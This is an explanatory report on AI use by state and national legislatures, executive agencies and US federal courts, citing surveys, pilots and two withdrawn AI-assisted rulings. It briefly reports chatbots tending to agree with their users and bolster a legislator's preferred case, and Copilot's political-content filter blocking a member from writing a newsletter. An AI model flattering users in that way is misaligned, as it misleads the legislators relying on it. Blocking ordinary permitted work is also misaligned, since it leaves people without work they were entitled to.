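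Time pressure also pushes members towards AI. The Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days in February 2026, according to *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (Irwin, 2026). Even working two ten-hour days on nothing else, a member would have had less than 11 minutes per bill. Stephanie Sawyer Clayton, a Democrat who reads the testimony herself, told Irwin that many colleagues turn to chatbots because "they have no other choice", and blamed the leadership for rushing the session. AI summaries help members in that position, but they could also make it easier for leaders to defend such a schedule.

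Members of better-staffed legislatures use AI too. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reported that most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a March 2026 poll used AI in their work. The legislature has 132 members, and those who use AI may have been more likely to reply.

### Legislative staff

Most reports quote a National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) survey, which found that the share of legislative staff who use AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025. The survey is very small, with 79 responses from 40 states in 2024 according to Route Fifty's *State officials should use ‘safety goggles’ when implementing AI, Minnesota official says* (2025), so 20 percent was about 16 people. In both years 16 respondents said their office had an AI policy. McNally gives this share as 20 percent and then 23.5 percent, which implies about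 68 responses in 2025. The number of AI users therefore rose from about 16 to about 30, and the share with a policy rose only because fewer people replied. NCSL's Will Clark thinks the true level of use is higher, since some staff won't admit to it.

State technology offices are ahead of legislatures in using generative AI. In a survey by their national association, 82 percent of employees in these offices used it, up from 53 percent a year earlier (Route Fifty's *Generative AI’s state government use ticks up* (2025)). The comparison with legislative staff is a poor one, because people who run computer systems tend to adopt new software early, and bill drafters have more reason to be careful.

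Some legislatures have bought AI tools for their staff. Massachusetts gave its legislative staff Copilot in summer 2025. In the Iowa House's 2025 session, staff from both parties' caucuses used a specialised product called Legible to track more than 2,000 bills and ask questions about their text. Since each party had its own staff reading the answers, a slanted summary would have had a fair chance of being noticed. Kansas has no imminent plans to add AI to its bill-tracking system, which is already years late. Its legislature's technology chief, Altaf Uddin, also doesn't want AI to draft bills, because one dropped "not" can reverse a law's meaning.

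In April 2026, Idaho's Legislative Services Office issued two guides and ran training sessions to teach its staff to use AI. One guide takes staff through a real task, writing the legislature's budget committee a summary of the money appropriated to a state treatment centre. The prompts ask ChatGPT to find the relevant part of the appropriation bill, compare it with the budget book and write one page. Staff then check every figure by hand. This suits a small office well, because staff have only one page to verify and already have both source documents. A small team of the office's IT analysts wrote the guides, so other states could do the same at little cost.

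Washington's legislature is dealing with the legal question of whether the prompts staff type into a chatbot are public records, an issue few private companies face. If they are, a lobbyist could request them and learn which objections to a bill worry the member most. Staff who know this may go back to private accounts or use the chatbot less.

### Copied bills

Before chatbots, legislators without staff got much of their help from lobbyists, who offer expertise, research and drafting for free. In Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier attribute the fact that the legislatures with the fewest resources copy the most bill text to this need for help. If a lack of staff causes the copying, a chatbot that can research and draft should reduce it. But some of the copying may have another cause, since a small state has good reason to copy a law that already works in a neighboring state, however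 many drafters it employs.

Before introducing the State Information Practices Act, Priestley asked a language model how other states protect the personal data they hold. It led her to a California law, and she then asked the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, whether it had been involved. She based her bill on California's, she told McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* AI did not replace outside help, since she still borrowed a bill and took advice from an outside group. But it did make her more independent, because she approached the group herself instead of waiting for a lobbyist to arrive with a draft.

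Outside groups can use the same tools. Legislative staff have told Priestley they worry that lobbyists will write amendments with AI and give them directly to a committee chair, and that the text will become law before any legislative lawyer reads it. She knows of no case so far. Model bills can also strengthen governors. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that supplies them to state legislators, has adopted one that would create an office like Virginia's ORM, giving the governor of any state that passed it a stronger central office for reviewing rules.

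Nobody seems to have measured whether copying of model bills has fallen since 2023. Repeating the research that Sanders and Schneier cite would not settle the question, because a chatbot can reword a model bill in seconds, and text-matching software would then count it as original. A better study would compare what the bills do, such as whom they exempt and what penalties they set.

### Vendors and lobbyists

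Legislators can ask lobbyists whom they represent, and often another lobbyist argues the other side. A chatbot has no client on most subjects, so Roe can probably trust Grok's summary of other states' farm laws more than a seed company's. But a chatbot's mistakes spread more widely. If legislators in 30 states ask the same model how to define "personal data", 30 bills could contain the same bad definition, and none of the members would know where it came from. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may also steer drafters towards what earlier legislatures did.

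Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Priestley pointed out that legislators are often looking for evidence to support a bill, so the model may just help them make the case they started with. An opposing lobbyist has an incentive to tell them about the bill's flaws.

AI companies have interests in laws on AI, privacy and data centres. Priestley wondered whether a model would provide evidence of AI's risks, and was surprised when it did. That is mildly reassuring, but her question was an obvious one, and it would be much harder to notice if a model suggested a slightly narrower definition of "high-risk system". Checking one company's model against a rival's works well for farm law, but the companies may share an interest in AI regulation, so members still need advice from someone who doesn't work for any of them.

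Vulcan differs from other vendors because it has a view about how government should work. Jones was a fellow at the Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, and told VPM News that AI could "supplant the unelected administrative state". Its tool may still classify rules fairly, and Jones told Reason that it is neutral. Virginia could have tested its neutrality by giving the same rules to a second model and having lawyers examine the disagreements, much as Coglianese recommends testing several models. A legislature that bought such a tool would need to run the same test and have a few lawyers of its own to read the results.

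## Parliaments and governments in Brazil, Italy and the United Kingdom

Congress has been slower than US agencies to connect AI to its own records, and its staff seldom use AI to check what agencies do. This may be true of legislatures everywhere, or it may have American causes, such as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment or each member's freedom to run their own office.

Other countries can help decide between these explanations, but many organise the two branches differently. In a parliamentary system the government usually has a majority in the elected chamber, because it loses office if the chamber turns against it. Ministers propose most of the laws that pass, and members of the governing parties seldom want to prove their own ministers wrong. Parliament's separate analytical capacity is therefore mostly in its committees, its library and the opposition parties. An AI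 tool might change the balance between the branches if it helps a committee clerk check a minister's figures, but not if it helps a government backbencher write a speech.

Italy and the United Kingdom work this way. Brazil elects its president separately, so of the three its legislature is the most like Congress.

### Brazil's Ulysses

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, was working on its own AI with computer scientists at the University of São Paulo in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Apolitical's *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks* lists the problems it wanted to solve. Staff transcribed debates by hand and painstakingly checked whether new bills resembled old ones, and the public sent in more comments on bills than anyone could digest. The Chamber named the system Ulysses, after Ulysses Guimarães, who presided over the assembly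 that wrote the 1988 constitution. The system consists of separate modules, each for one job.

One module sorts bills, laws, speeches, studies and news articles into a fixed list of themes, such as health or the economy, and the Chamber's website builds a page for each theme. The Chamber describes the module in *Thematic classification of portal content* (2024), published by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments.

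Another tool routes members' requests to groups of experts in the Legislative Consultancy, the Chamber's department of specialists. According to the OECD's *Ulysses* (2026), the software suggests up to three groups for each request and sends the request automatically when its confidence is above 90 percent. This is a sensible job to automate, because an expert who receives the wrong request will notice and pass it on. However, the confidence figure is the model's own estimate and may be too high. The Chamber could check it by counting how many requests the experts send back.

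Mistakes with incoming bills matter more. Clerks have to check that each bill meets constitutional and procedural requirements, look for a similar bill to attach it to, and decide which committees should consider it. The OECD's *Ulysses* describes AI agents that examine the bill for each of these tasks. Clerks need to check the suggested matches carefully, because attached bills no longer go through the Chamber separately and a bad match could cause a member's proposal to be overlooked in favour of somebody else's.

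The module for citizens' comments groups them by meaning to identify the main arguments for and against a bill, according to the Chamber's description in IPU's *Analysis of citizens' opinions on bills* (2024). CRS's tool only sorts comments by whether they support or oppose a regulation. People who answer online polls are not a representative sample of the country, so the arguments are more useful than the poll totals.

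Ulysses is good evidence that legislatures can adopt AI early. The Chamber built most of these tools for shared staff, so it didn't need hundreds of members' offices to agree, a difficulty that slowed the US House. The evidence about results is weaker. The Chamber has kept adding modules for years, which suggests that it finds them useful, but comparing how long members waited for an expert's answer before and after the routing tool was introduced would be a much better measure.

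All four modules also work on the Chamber's own documents. A deputy who finds the right expert sooner may ask a minister a better question, but the ministry still holds the records.

### Italy's prototypes

Italy's Chamber of Deputies started later and more publicly. In February 2024, a committee of deputies that supervises the Chamber's research and documentation, chaired by Chamber vice-president Anna Ascani, published a report on AI, *Utilizzare l'intelligenza artificiale a supporto del lavoro parlamentare* (2024). At the same time, the committee invited proposals for using generative AI. According to Espansione TV's *IA sia strumento per servire l'umanità e non viceversa* (2024), the invitation was open to young scholars, researchers, university centres and research bodies, and the Chamber wanted help with finding and organising reliable information, among other tasks. In the invitation,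 *Manifestazione d'interesse per la raccolta di proposte per l'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale generativa*, the Chamber called generative AI an unprecedented challenge and opportunity.

This produced three kinds of tool, which Taglialatela describes in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Norma works with complex documents, a set of aids helps with drafting texts and amendments, and DepuChat is meant to make deputies more accountable to citizens. All were still pilots when Taglialatela wrote. The Chamber calls its approach "augmented intelligence". The tools rely on certified data, and people oversee their output. The Chamber has also written internal rules for its generative AI trials, which the Italian Senate's conference dossier, *The age of Artificial Intelligence*, covers in several pages.

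The restriction to certified data is a good safeguard against invented laws and cases, because a deputy's aide can open the official document behind an answer. But official documents are not necessarily independent of the government. When the European Union (EU) proposes a law, the Italian government sends the Senate an analytical report within about twenty days, covering the proposal's legal, financial and social effects and how the negotiations are likely to go. Even a perfect AI summary of this report would only give senators the government's view of the proposal more quickly.

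That example comes from COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report*, a survey by the body that brings together the EU affairs committees of the national parliaments. The survey shows the same dependence across Europe. Parliaments can object to an EU proposal if they think their own countries could deal with the matter better. To judge this, 31 parliaments or chambers use input from their government, 23 use their own experts and only ten use outside academic or similar analysis. For especially complex proposals, 29 ask the government for explanatory material. The Dutch lower house is trying a different approach, with two academics assessing at a very early stage what a proposal would mean for the Netherlands.

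Of the 36 parliaments and chambers that answered COSAC's questions on AI, 27 had some AI tool. Seventeen used outside products, 12 had built their own, and two of these did both. Thirty of the 36 said what the tools were for, and could give several answers.

| Purpose | Parliaments or chambers |
|---|---|
| Drafting or summarising documents | 18 |
| Research or finding information | 16 |
| Translation | 14 |
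| Analysing legislative proposals | 5 |
| Tracking EU legislation | 2 |
| Managing citizens' letters | 0 |

Only five European parliaments, including the Italian Senate, use AI to analyse bills. This is probably an undercount, because some of the work listed as research must also support scrutiny. Still, European parliaments have mostly started by using AI on text, as congressional offices did.

### Parlex

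The British government has built Parlex, an AI tool for studying Parliament. Developed by the Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it lets officials search Hansard, the official record of debates. Hansard grows by more than 500 pages each day, and DSIT notes in *Parlex*, the tool's official entry, that keyword searches often miss speeches that make a related point in different words.

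An official working on a plan to replace gas boilers, for example, could ask which members have complained about rural heating costs and what they objected to last time. The minister could then change the plan, or prepare an answer, before anyone in Parliament sees it.

The incubator's project page, *Parlex*, is subtitled "Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis". But when a member asked in October 2025 what data had trained the tool to forecast reactions, the minister Ian Murray replied that nobody had trained a new model and that Parlex was a search and analysis tool, not a new forecasting system (Parallel Parliament's *Government* (2025) reproduces the exchange). Both descriptions can be fair. A language model that reads a member's old speeches and suggests how the member might respond is making a rough forecast. The incubator could test the forecasts by giving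 the tool only the speeches made before some past bill, asking who would oppose the bill, and comparing the answer with the votes.

Parlex is still fairly new. Five government teams piloted the incubator's productivity tools, including Parlex, in November 2025, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Ministers can probably learn less about their own side from Parlex than from the whips, the party managers whose job is to know how members will vote. It should be more useful for learning about members of the House of Lords and the smaller parties, and for officials who have never dealt with Parliament.

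Parlex lets the government search Hansard, which is public, so anyone, including the opposition, can build the same tool. But the advice that officials give ministers is mostly private, and no committee can search it. A larger budget for Parliament would not fix this imbalance.

### What the House of Commons permits

Parliament is also improving its own search. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, April 2026), by a senior Commons official, describes work on searching Hansard by meaning instead of by keyword. In December 2025 Parliament's digital staff and the AI company Faculty finished a prototype that connects AI tools to parliamentary data through a standard interface.

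The most instructive trial concerned written questions, which members use to get facts from ministers. In the six months before April 2026, they submitted more than 500 on some days, against a historical average of about 300. Davies gives no reason for the rise, though chatbots do make questions very quick to write. The Table Office, whose clerks edit the questions to fit the rules, wanted software to do this. Several months of work produced an AI search tool that makes duplicate questions much easier to find, but less progress on editing, and the office eventually coped by reducing the number of rules. Unlike bad amendments, written questions make work for the executive, because departments have to answer them.

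Committees are more central to parliamentary oversight. House of Lords staff have built a prototype that summarises written evidence submitted to committee inquiries. Parliament now has to test it with committees and make it reliable enough for both Houses. The House of Commons Library, which serves MPs roughly as CRS serves Congress, has written its own AI guidance for researchers, including advice on prompts, and is testing ways to use AI in its papers without adding errors or bias.

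Parliament also piloted the full version of Microsoft's Copilot, which can read a user's files, and found a problem with file permissions late in the pilot. Copilot can find any file a user has permission to open, and over the years staff had shared documents through links that gave access to more people than anyone remembered. Copilot could have included confidential committee papers in answers to people who weren't meant to see them. Parliament paused the full rollout to check old permissions. The US Senate's Copilot Chat avoids this risk because it can't search files.

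Even so, the British Parliament has tested agents, while the Senate had not reviewed any as of April 2026. One agent searches the research staff's internal site, and Davies calls the results promising for very little set-up. Another, built to sort a member's inbox and forward constituents' cases to a caseworker, proved too costly and complicated, and staff are rebuilding it with a cheaper tool. An early agent for the call centre inexplicably began answering in French. Copilot's filter on political content caused problems here too, and stopped one member from using it to write a newsletter.

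The UK Parliament aims to have 1,000 active users of the full Copilot by April 2027. The government gave it to 20,000 employees in a single trial more than two years before that date. But the civil service has over half a million staff and the two Houses have a few thousand, so 1,000 users would be a larger share of Parliament's workforce than 20,000 was of the civil service. Parliament is adopting Copilot later than the government, but hardly for lack of interest.

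### Two trials in the civil service

Davies complains that the people involved in a parliamentary AI project often disagree about how much it was worth. For example, estimates of the time saved by the duplicate-question search vary. The civil service had the same problem on a larger scale in 2025, when two official evaluations of Copilot reached very different conclusions from trials that both ran from October to December 2024.

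The Government Digital Service ran the trial with 20,000 employees from several departments. They reported that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year. Like Colorado's figures for Gemini, these were the users' own estimates.

The Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 of its staff, most of them volunteers and the rest chosen at random. Its evaluators used diaries and interviews. They also watched people do set tasks with Copilot and compared them with people who did the tasks without it. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although staff had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved time on data analysis. The department found no firm evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

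Low usage may explain part of the difference. The department's users took an average of 72 actions with Copilot over 63 working days, little more than one a day, so each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach the other trial's figure. That is possible for summarising a long document but not for writing an email. The second trial is more reliable because it observed some of the work, although few people did the set tasks and productivity wasn't its main subject. Both trials tested Copilot as it was in late 2024, and the models behind these products have improved greatly since then, above all at data analysis.

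For the balance between government and Parliament, the finding on Excel matters more than the average, because a department's advantage over a select committee comes largely from its data and the people who can work with them. If Copilot mostly sped up summaries, the Commons Library could have gained as much from it as the ministries did.

### How many parliaments use AI

Ulysses and the British pilots come from legislatures with money and technical staff. For the rest of the world, the best source is the IPU, which held a meeting in Rome in May 2026 for officials from 23 parliaments. Its summary, *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), cites preliminary survey data in which 88 percent of parliaments say they use AI. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, reports that the full survey covers 118 chambers in 89 countries.

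Two years earlier, the figure in the IPU's *World e-Parliament Report 2024* (2024) was 29 percent, but that was the share of respondents who said AI was becoming more widely adopted in their parliament. A chamber with one transcription program might have said no to that question and yes to the later one, so use has risen, but nobody can say by how much. "Using AI" also covers anything from subtitles to the Ulysses system. The 2024 respondents mentioned transcription, translation and cybersecurity, which are useful but have little to do with scrutinising a government.

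Parliaments' rules on AI lag behind its use. In 2024 only 14 percent of parliaments had internal rules on AI. Officials in Rome reported that much use is informal and undeclared, and that some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any contract that protects the data. Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) covered a study of undeclared use. The officials in Rome thought bans seldom work, and one parliament has instead given unofficial tools a supervised way to connect to its systems. Rey adds that plans for governing AI in parliaments mostly assign duties to staff and don't specify what elected members should be accountable for.

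The IPU surveys only parliaments, so its figures can't show which of them trail their own governments. *Call for Papers on Artificial Intelligence in Parliament*, by the political scientists Bromo, Gambacciani and Pinto, invites research on whether AI changes the imbalance of resources between parliaments and governments.

Wealth probably matters more than the type of legislature. In the 2024 survey, about two thirds of parliaments in low-income countries were in the least digitally advanced group. The officials in Rome said parliaments' main shortage is skilled staff, ahead of money, especially in smaller and developing countries. Most parliaments have no dedicated AI staff and add the work to existing employees' duties. One parliament represented in Rome had lost a model two weeks earlier, when the supplier switched it off, and had to find, test and approve another at short notice. A parliament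 with a technical team can do that, but one whose only IT officer also runs the website may have to stop using the tool.

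## AI in the courts

Courts are better placed than parliaments to use AI in overseeing agencies. The parliaments that have gone furthest with AI still use it mostly on their own documents, while ministries keep the records that oversight depends on. When someone sues over an agency's decision, however, the agency has to hand over the file behind it. AI can't give Congress the will to supervise agencies, as Caputo concedes, but a judge deciding such a lawsuit has little choice about reviewing the agency's decision.

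### What judges have to analyse

A judge who reviews an agency's decision checks the agency's stated reasons against the administrative record, which holds the studies, comments and memos the agency had when it decided. The judge also has to interpret the statute, because a well-reasoned rule is still unlawful if Congress never authorised it.

Judges can't redo an agency's science. Caputo describes how they came to review mainly an agency's procedure, and how those who do examine the substance tend to ask whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. *Loper Bright* ended a similar shortcut for interpreting statutes. Suppose a law tells an agency to regulate "major" sources of a pollutant, and the agency, an industry group and an environmental group each propose a different threshold. A judge used to ask only whether the agency's threshold was reasonable, but now has to weigh all three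 against the wording, the rest of the statute and its history.

Another 2024 Supreme Court ruling, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, gave courts more cases as well as harder ones by moving some disputes over civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to federal court.

Judges have little help with technical questions such as emissions modelling. Each has a few law clerks, usually recent law graduates who know no more about the subject than the judge does, so judges rely on the parties to point out what matters in their briefs. Federal courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits and 42,000 appeals a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. That is more than 470 suits for each of the 630 active district judges, although magistrate and semi-retired judges take some of the work. The 177 active appeals judges normally sit in panels of three.

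### Two withdrawn rulings

In summer 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both for an explanation, and they replied in October.

The first ruling came on 30 June in a securities lawsuit involving the company CorMedix. Neals (2025), the New Jersey judge in the case, explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against both his rules and the school's. The court then released an early draft that had not gone through the usual checks. The defendants' lawyers pointed out the mistakes on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the ruling.

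The second ruling had more to do with checking government power, though at the state level. On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) says that a law clerk drafted the order with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that, as with the first ruling, the draft was issued without review. He replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. The Senate Judiciary Committee said that the two rulings misquoted state law, mentioned people who were not in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

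Both judges blamed the errors on skipped review, and a normal citation check would probably have caught many of them. But in each case the defendants' lawyers were the ones who pointed them out. An agency that loses a case has lawyers who will go through the ruling line by line, while a person without a lawyer who sues an agency and loses may not notice an invented precedent. AI errors that favour the government are therefore more likely to go uncorrected.

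The judges chose different remedies. Neals put in writing his ban on using generative AI to research or draft rulings. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. Wingate's rule is better because it catches invented cases whether a chatbot or a clerk produced them. Neals's ban is harder to apply because, as he notes in his letter, ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in. Other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

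### The interim guidance

On 31 July 2025, eleven days after Wingate's order, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff. It did not publish the text, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described the contents in a letter to Grassley. The guidance allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI tools. It cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that they verify everything an AI tool produces. Judges and staff remain accountable for the work and should consider whether to disclose that they used AI. The guidance encourages each court to define the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

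The guidance recommends "extreme caution" when using AI for novel legal questions. This is sensible, since a model has no precedent to draw on, but it also discourages AI use where agency cases have become harder, because many of the questions that judges left to agencies under *Chevron* are new to the courts.

Nothing had replaced the guidance by September 2026. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said then that the task force had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the guidance. More should follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, District Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Law360 in *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags*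 (2026).

Formal court rules have moved even more slowly. In August 2025 a judicial committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would let judges regulate opinion evidence produced by machine learning when no expert witness testifies about it. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, the wider effort to write AI rules has since stalled over the burden on lawyers and the difficulty of defining AI, and officials are close to shelving it. The delay matters less for courts' oversight of agencies than for trials, because judges usually review an agency's decision on the written record, without witnesses.

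### How judges use AI

The best evidence of how judges use AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The paper surveyed a random sample of 502 judges, drawn from 1,738 active federal judges, by email in December 2025, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied.

Of the judges who replied, 61.6 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Because so few replied, the 61.6 percent figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to reply, which could skew the results in either direction, as four judges wrote back only to say that they didn't use it.

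Only six appeals judges replied to the survey. Challenges to many major rules, including national air quality standards, go straight to an appeals court, so the survey provides very little evidence about the judges who matter most for checking agencies.

Judges preferred AI built into legal research products such as Westlaw to general chatbots. 30.0 percent reported using AI for legal research, their most common use, and only 15.5 percent used it to review documents. Research tools help judges interpret statutes, which they are already trained to do. Document review tools would help them more with an agency's record, where the agency's advantage over the court is greatest.

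About a third of the judges allowed staff in their chambers to use AI, 20.4 percent prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without a formal ban and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Court administrators had not offered training to 45.5 percent of the judges, and 15.7 percent weren't sure whether training had been offered. Three quarters of the judges who were offered training attended.

Since the survey, judges have tried using AI to draft jury instructions and procedural histories and to prepare questions for hearings. Anthony Porcelli, a magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool to research a question during a hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). These uses save time, but none helps a judge better understand an agency's evidence.

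### Searching an agency's record

Courts could gain more from AI than Congress could because they can get the evidence, while congressional committees often have to negotiate for documents. In a lawsuit, an agency that withholds the evidence for its decision is likely to lose, since the judge can uphold the decision only based on the record. An agency may still leave out documents that hurt its case, but the challenger can ask the judge to order a complete record.

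A court could use AI to search a record like that of the fine-particle standard's revision, which drew 700,000 comments. If a challenger argued that the agency had ignored a technical objection to its air monitors, a clerk today would read the passages each side cites and perhaps a little around them. With a suitable tool, the clerk could find every comment that raised the objection and every passage in which the agency responded, then check the results against the original pages. Caputo thinks such searches would let courts test an agency's assumptions instead of just confirming that a paper trail exists. Caputo also thinks judges should defer to agencies that audit their AI.

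The parties to a lawsuit also have a reason to check the answers a court gets from AI. If a clerk's tool misses an agency's response to an objection, the agency's lawyers will probably have cited that response in their brief. A legislative committee aide who asks a chatbot the same question has no opposing party to correct the answer.

The main limit on AI's usefulness to judges is that they normally decide only the arguments the parties have made. If a clerk's AI tool found a serious flaw that nobody had raised, the judge would have to hear from both sides before ruling on it. The larger gain may therefore come from challengers' use of AI. An environmental group with two lawyers could search the record about as thoroughly as the Justice Department, and the judge would get a better brief without using AI.

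Better search also does nothing about a harmful rule that no one has the money or legal standing to contest.

### More filings

AI also makes it cheaper to sue. This effect is easiest to measure among people who file without a lawyer, because they used to have the most trouble producing legal documents. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases, along with 46 million entries from court dockets, the official lists of what happens in each case.

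| Measure | Before generative AI | Most recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 (average, fiscal 2005–22) | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Self-represented share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries in first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 (spring 2025) |
| Docket entries in first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 (spring 2025) |
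| Complaints containing AI-written text | 0.1% (2019–22) | 18% (early 2026) |

The total number of early docket entries from self-represented cases rose 158 percent per court because there were more cases and more entries in each. The count includes judges' orders and scheduling notices as well as filings, and a one-line notice counts the same as a 60-page motion, so it only roughly measures how much more judges have to read.

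*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same rise in the share of plaintiffs without lawyers, and put that share at 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reported figures from Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, showing that employment suits filed without a lawyer rose 49 percent in 2025.

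AI probably caused much of this increase, though neither study can prove it. The self-represented share had barely moved in almost two decades, and in 2025 all but six states exceeded their previous peak, which makes a local cause unlikely. But the AI-written text that Cohen-Sasson detected doesn't account for the whole rise. Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9 percent of recent free-form complaints show signs of AI drafting, over and above the rate before ChatGPT, while roughly a third of recent self-represented cases are in excess of the old average. This comparison is loose because the two figures cover different sets of cases. Some people may use AI in ways that don't show in the complaint, such as to learn that they have a claim, and some of the growth may have another cause.

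The AI-drafted complaints look more professional but succeed no more often. They contain a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in comparable complaints, so a clerk has about 30 citations to check in a 5,000-word complaint instead of 22. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with AI-drafted complaints and 53.6 percent of the others. Even a quick dismissal requires someone to read the complaint, and judges must read filings by people without lawyers generously, looking for a valid claim despite technical faults.

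Courts have not yet slowed down. Shah and Levy found that about the same share of self-represented cases ended within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and clerks may be working faster or giving each case less attention, but completion times don't show which.

Shah and Levy warn that federal agencies could face more AI-drafted lawsuits than they can answer, with immigration and benefits appeals among the areas of greatest growth. In Cohen-Sasson's figures, however, the self-represented share of cases fell by 2.3 percentage points in Social Security and 3.7 points in immigration, two areas in which individuals often challenge an agency's decision. The number of self-represented cases could still have risen if the number filed by lawyers rose faster. The biggest increase was in "other statutory" cases, a mixed category that, in the courts' own coding, includes suits against agencies under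 the Administrative Procedure Act as well as consumer credit and many other types of case.

Even if few of the new cases involve agencies, they take time from the judges who review agency rules. A district judge with an extra hundred consumer and civil rights complaints to read has less time for a long record on a federal rule.

Agencies can also add to courts' workload. Courts limit the length of briefs but not of the record, so an agency can use AI to lengthen the record with longer justifications and more detailed replies to comments. Nobody appears to have measured whether records have grown since agencies got these tools.

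Congress sets the number of judges and has added few since 1990. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or even creating a new lower court to sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. They believe the interim guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI, but no such ban appears in the Administrative Office's letter, so judges could start using AI now.

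Some courts have started by using AI for paperwork. In the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, people without lawyers filed 49 percent of last year's appeals, often by hand. The court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, said the software lets the clerk's office tell people what to fix and doesn't reject their appeals.

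## What Congress can see of the executive's AI

Caputo's argument that AI makes oversight cheaper assumes that overseers have something to read. That assumption is hard to satisfy for the executive's own AI, because agencies hold the most important facts, such as how often a system errs and how often staff overrule it. An agency that withholds evidence from a committee often faces nothing worse than a letter of complaint, whereas one that withholds it from a judge will probably lose its case.

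### What Congress receives and what it has to ask for

Some information reaches Congress because a statute requires it. Agencies publish the use case inventory every year and must send committees thousands of recurring reports. Some laws also require agencies to notify Congress of particular decisions, such as banning a supplier on security grounds. In all these cases the executive writes the document and largely decides how much detail to include.

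Congress has to ask for anything else. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, so its requests should be harder to refuse than a member's letter. Committees can call officials to testify, though witnesses may know little about the software or choose to say little. Committees can also subpoena documents, but that usually takes the support of the majority party, which seldom wants to embarrass a president from its own party. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress mostly has to rely on slow lawsuits or on federal prosecutors, who work for the president.

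### Refused records

The clearest documented refusal is in GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Members of Congress had asked GAO what federal jobs DOGE's staff held, and whether those staff had completed ethics and records training and disclosed their finances. GAO put these questions to 25 agencies and the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House staff and OMB. The Executive Office answered some questions but supplied none of the records GAO wanted and ignored its requests for interviews. Ten of the agencies had not provided the information by 23 July 2026, 16 months after the audit began.

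GAO identified 206 DOGE staff in the Executive Office, partly from court filings and officials' public statements. Agencies gave GAO training and disclosure information on only 64 of them. At least 128 of the 206 had left by the time GAO published its report, a month after DOGE's temporary organisation closed.

Although the audit was about people, the refusal matters for AI too. DOGE staff built SweetREX, the tool that marks regulations for deletion, and the inventory doesn't cover AI deployed through DOGE. If GAO couldn't get these employees' training records, it would probably have had even more trouble finding out what their software did with an agency's data.

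Other agencies have refused GAO as well. *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (NOTUS, 2026) cites sources who said that GAO's leaders, at a staff meeting that May, named OMB, HUD, Commerce, Education and the Small Business Administration as particularly uncooperative. OMB compiles the AI inventory, and DOGE used SweetREX at HUD. Some agencies argued that GAO had no authority because the request came from a ranking member, the senior member of a committee's minority party and in 2026 a Democrat.

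For much of 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau refused to cooperate with a GAO review that Democrats had requested, so the analysts worked from court filings, official notices and press releases. AI would have helped them read that material faster, but they would still have had only what the bureau had published or been forced to disclose in a lawsuit.

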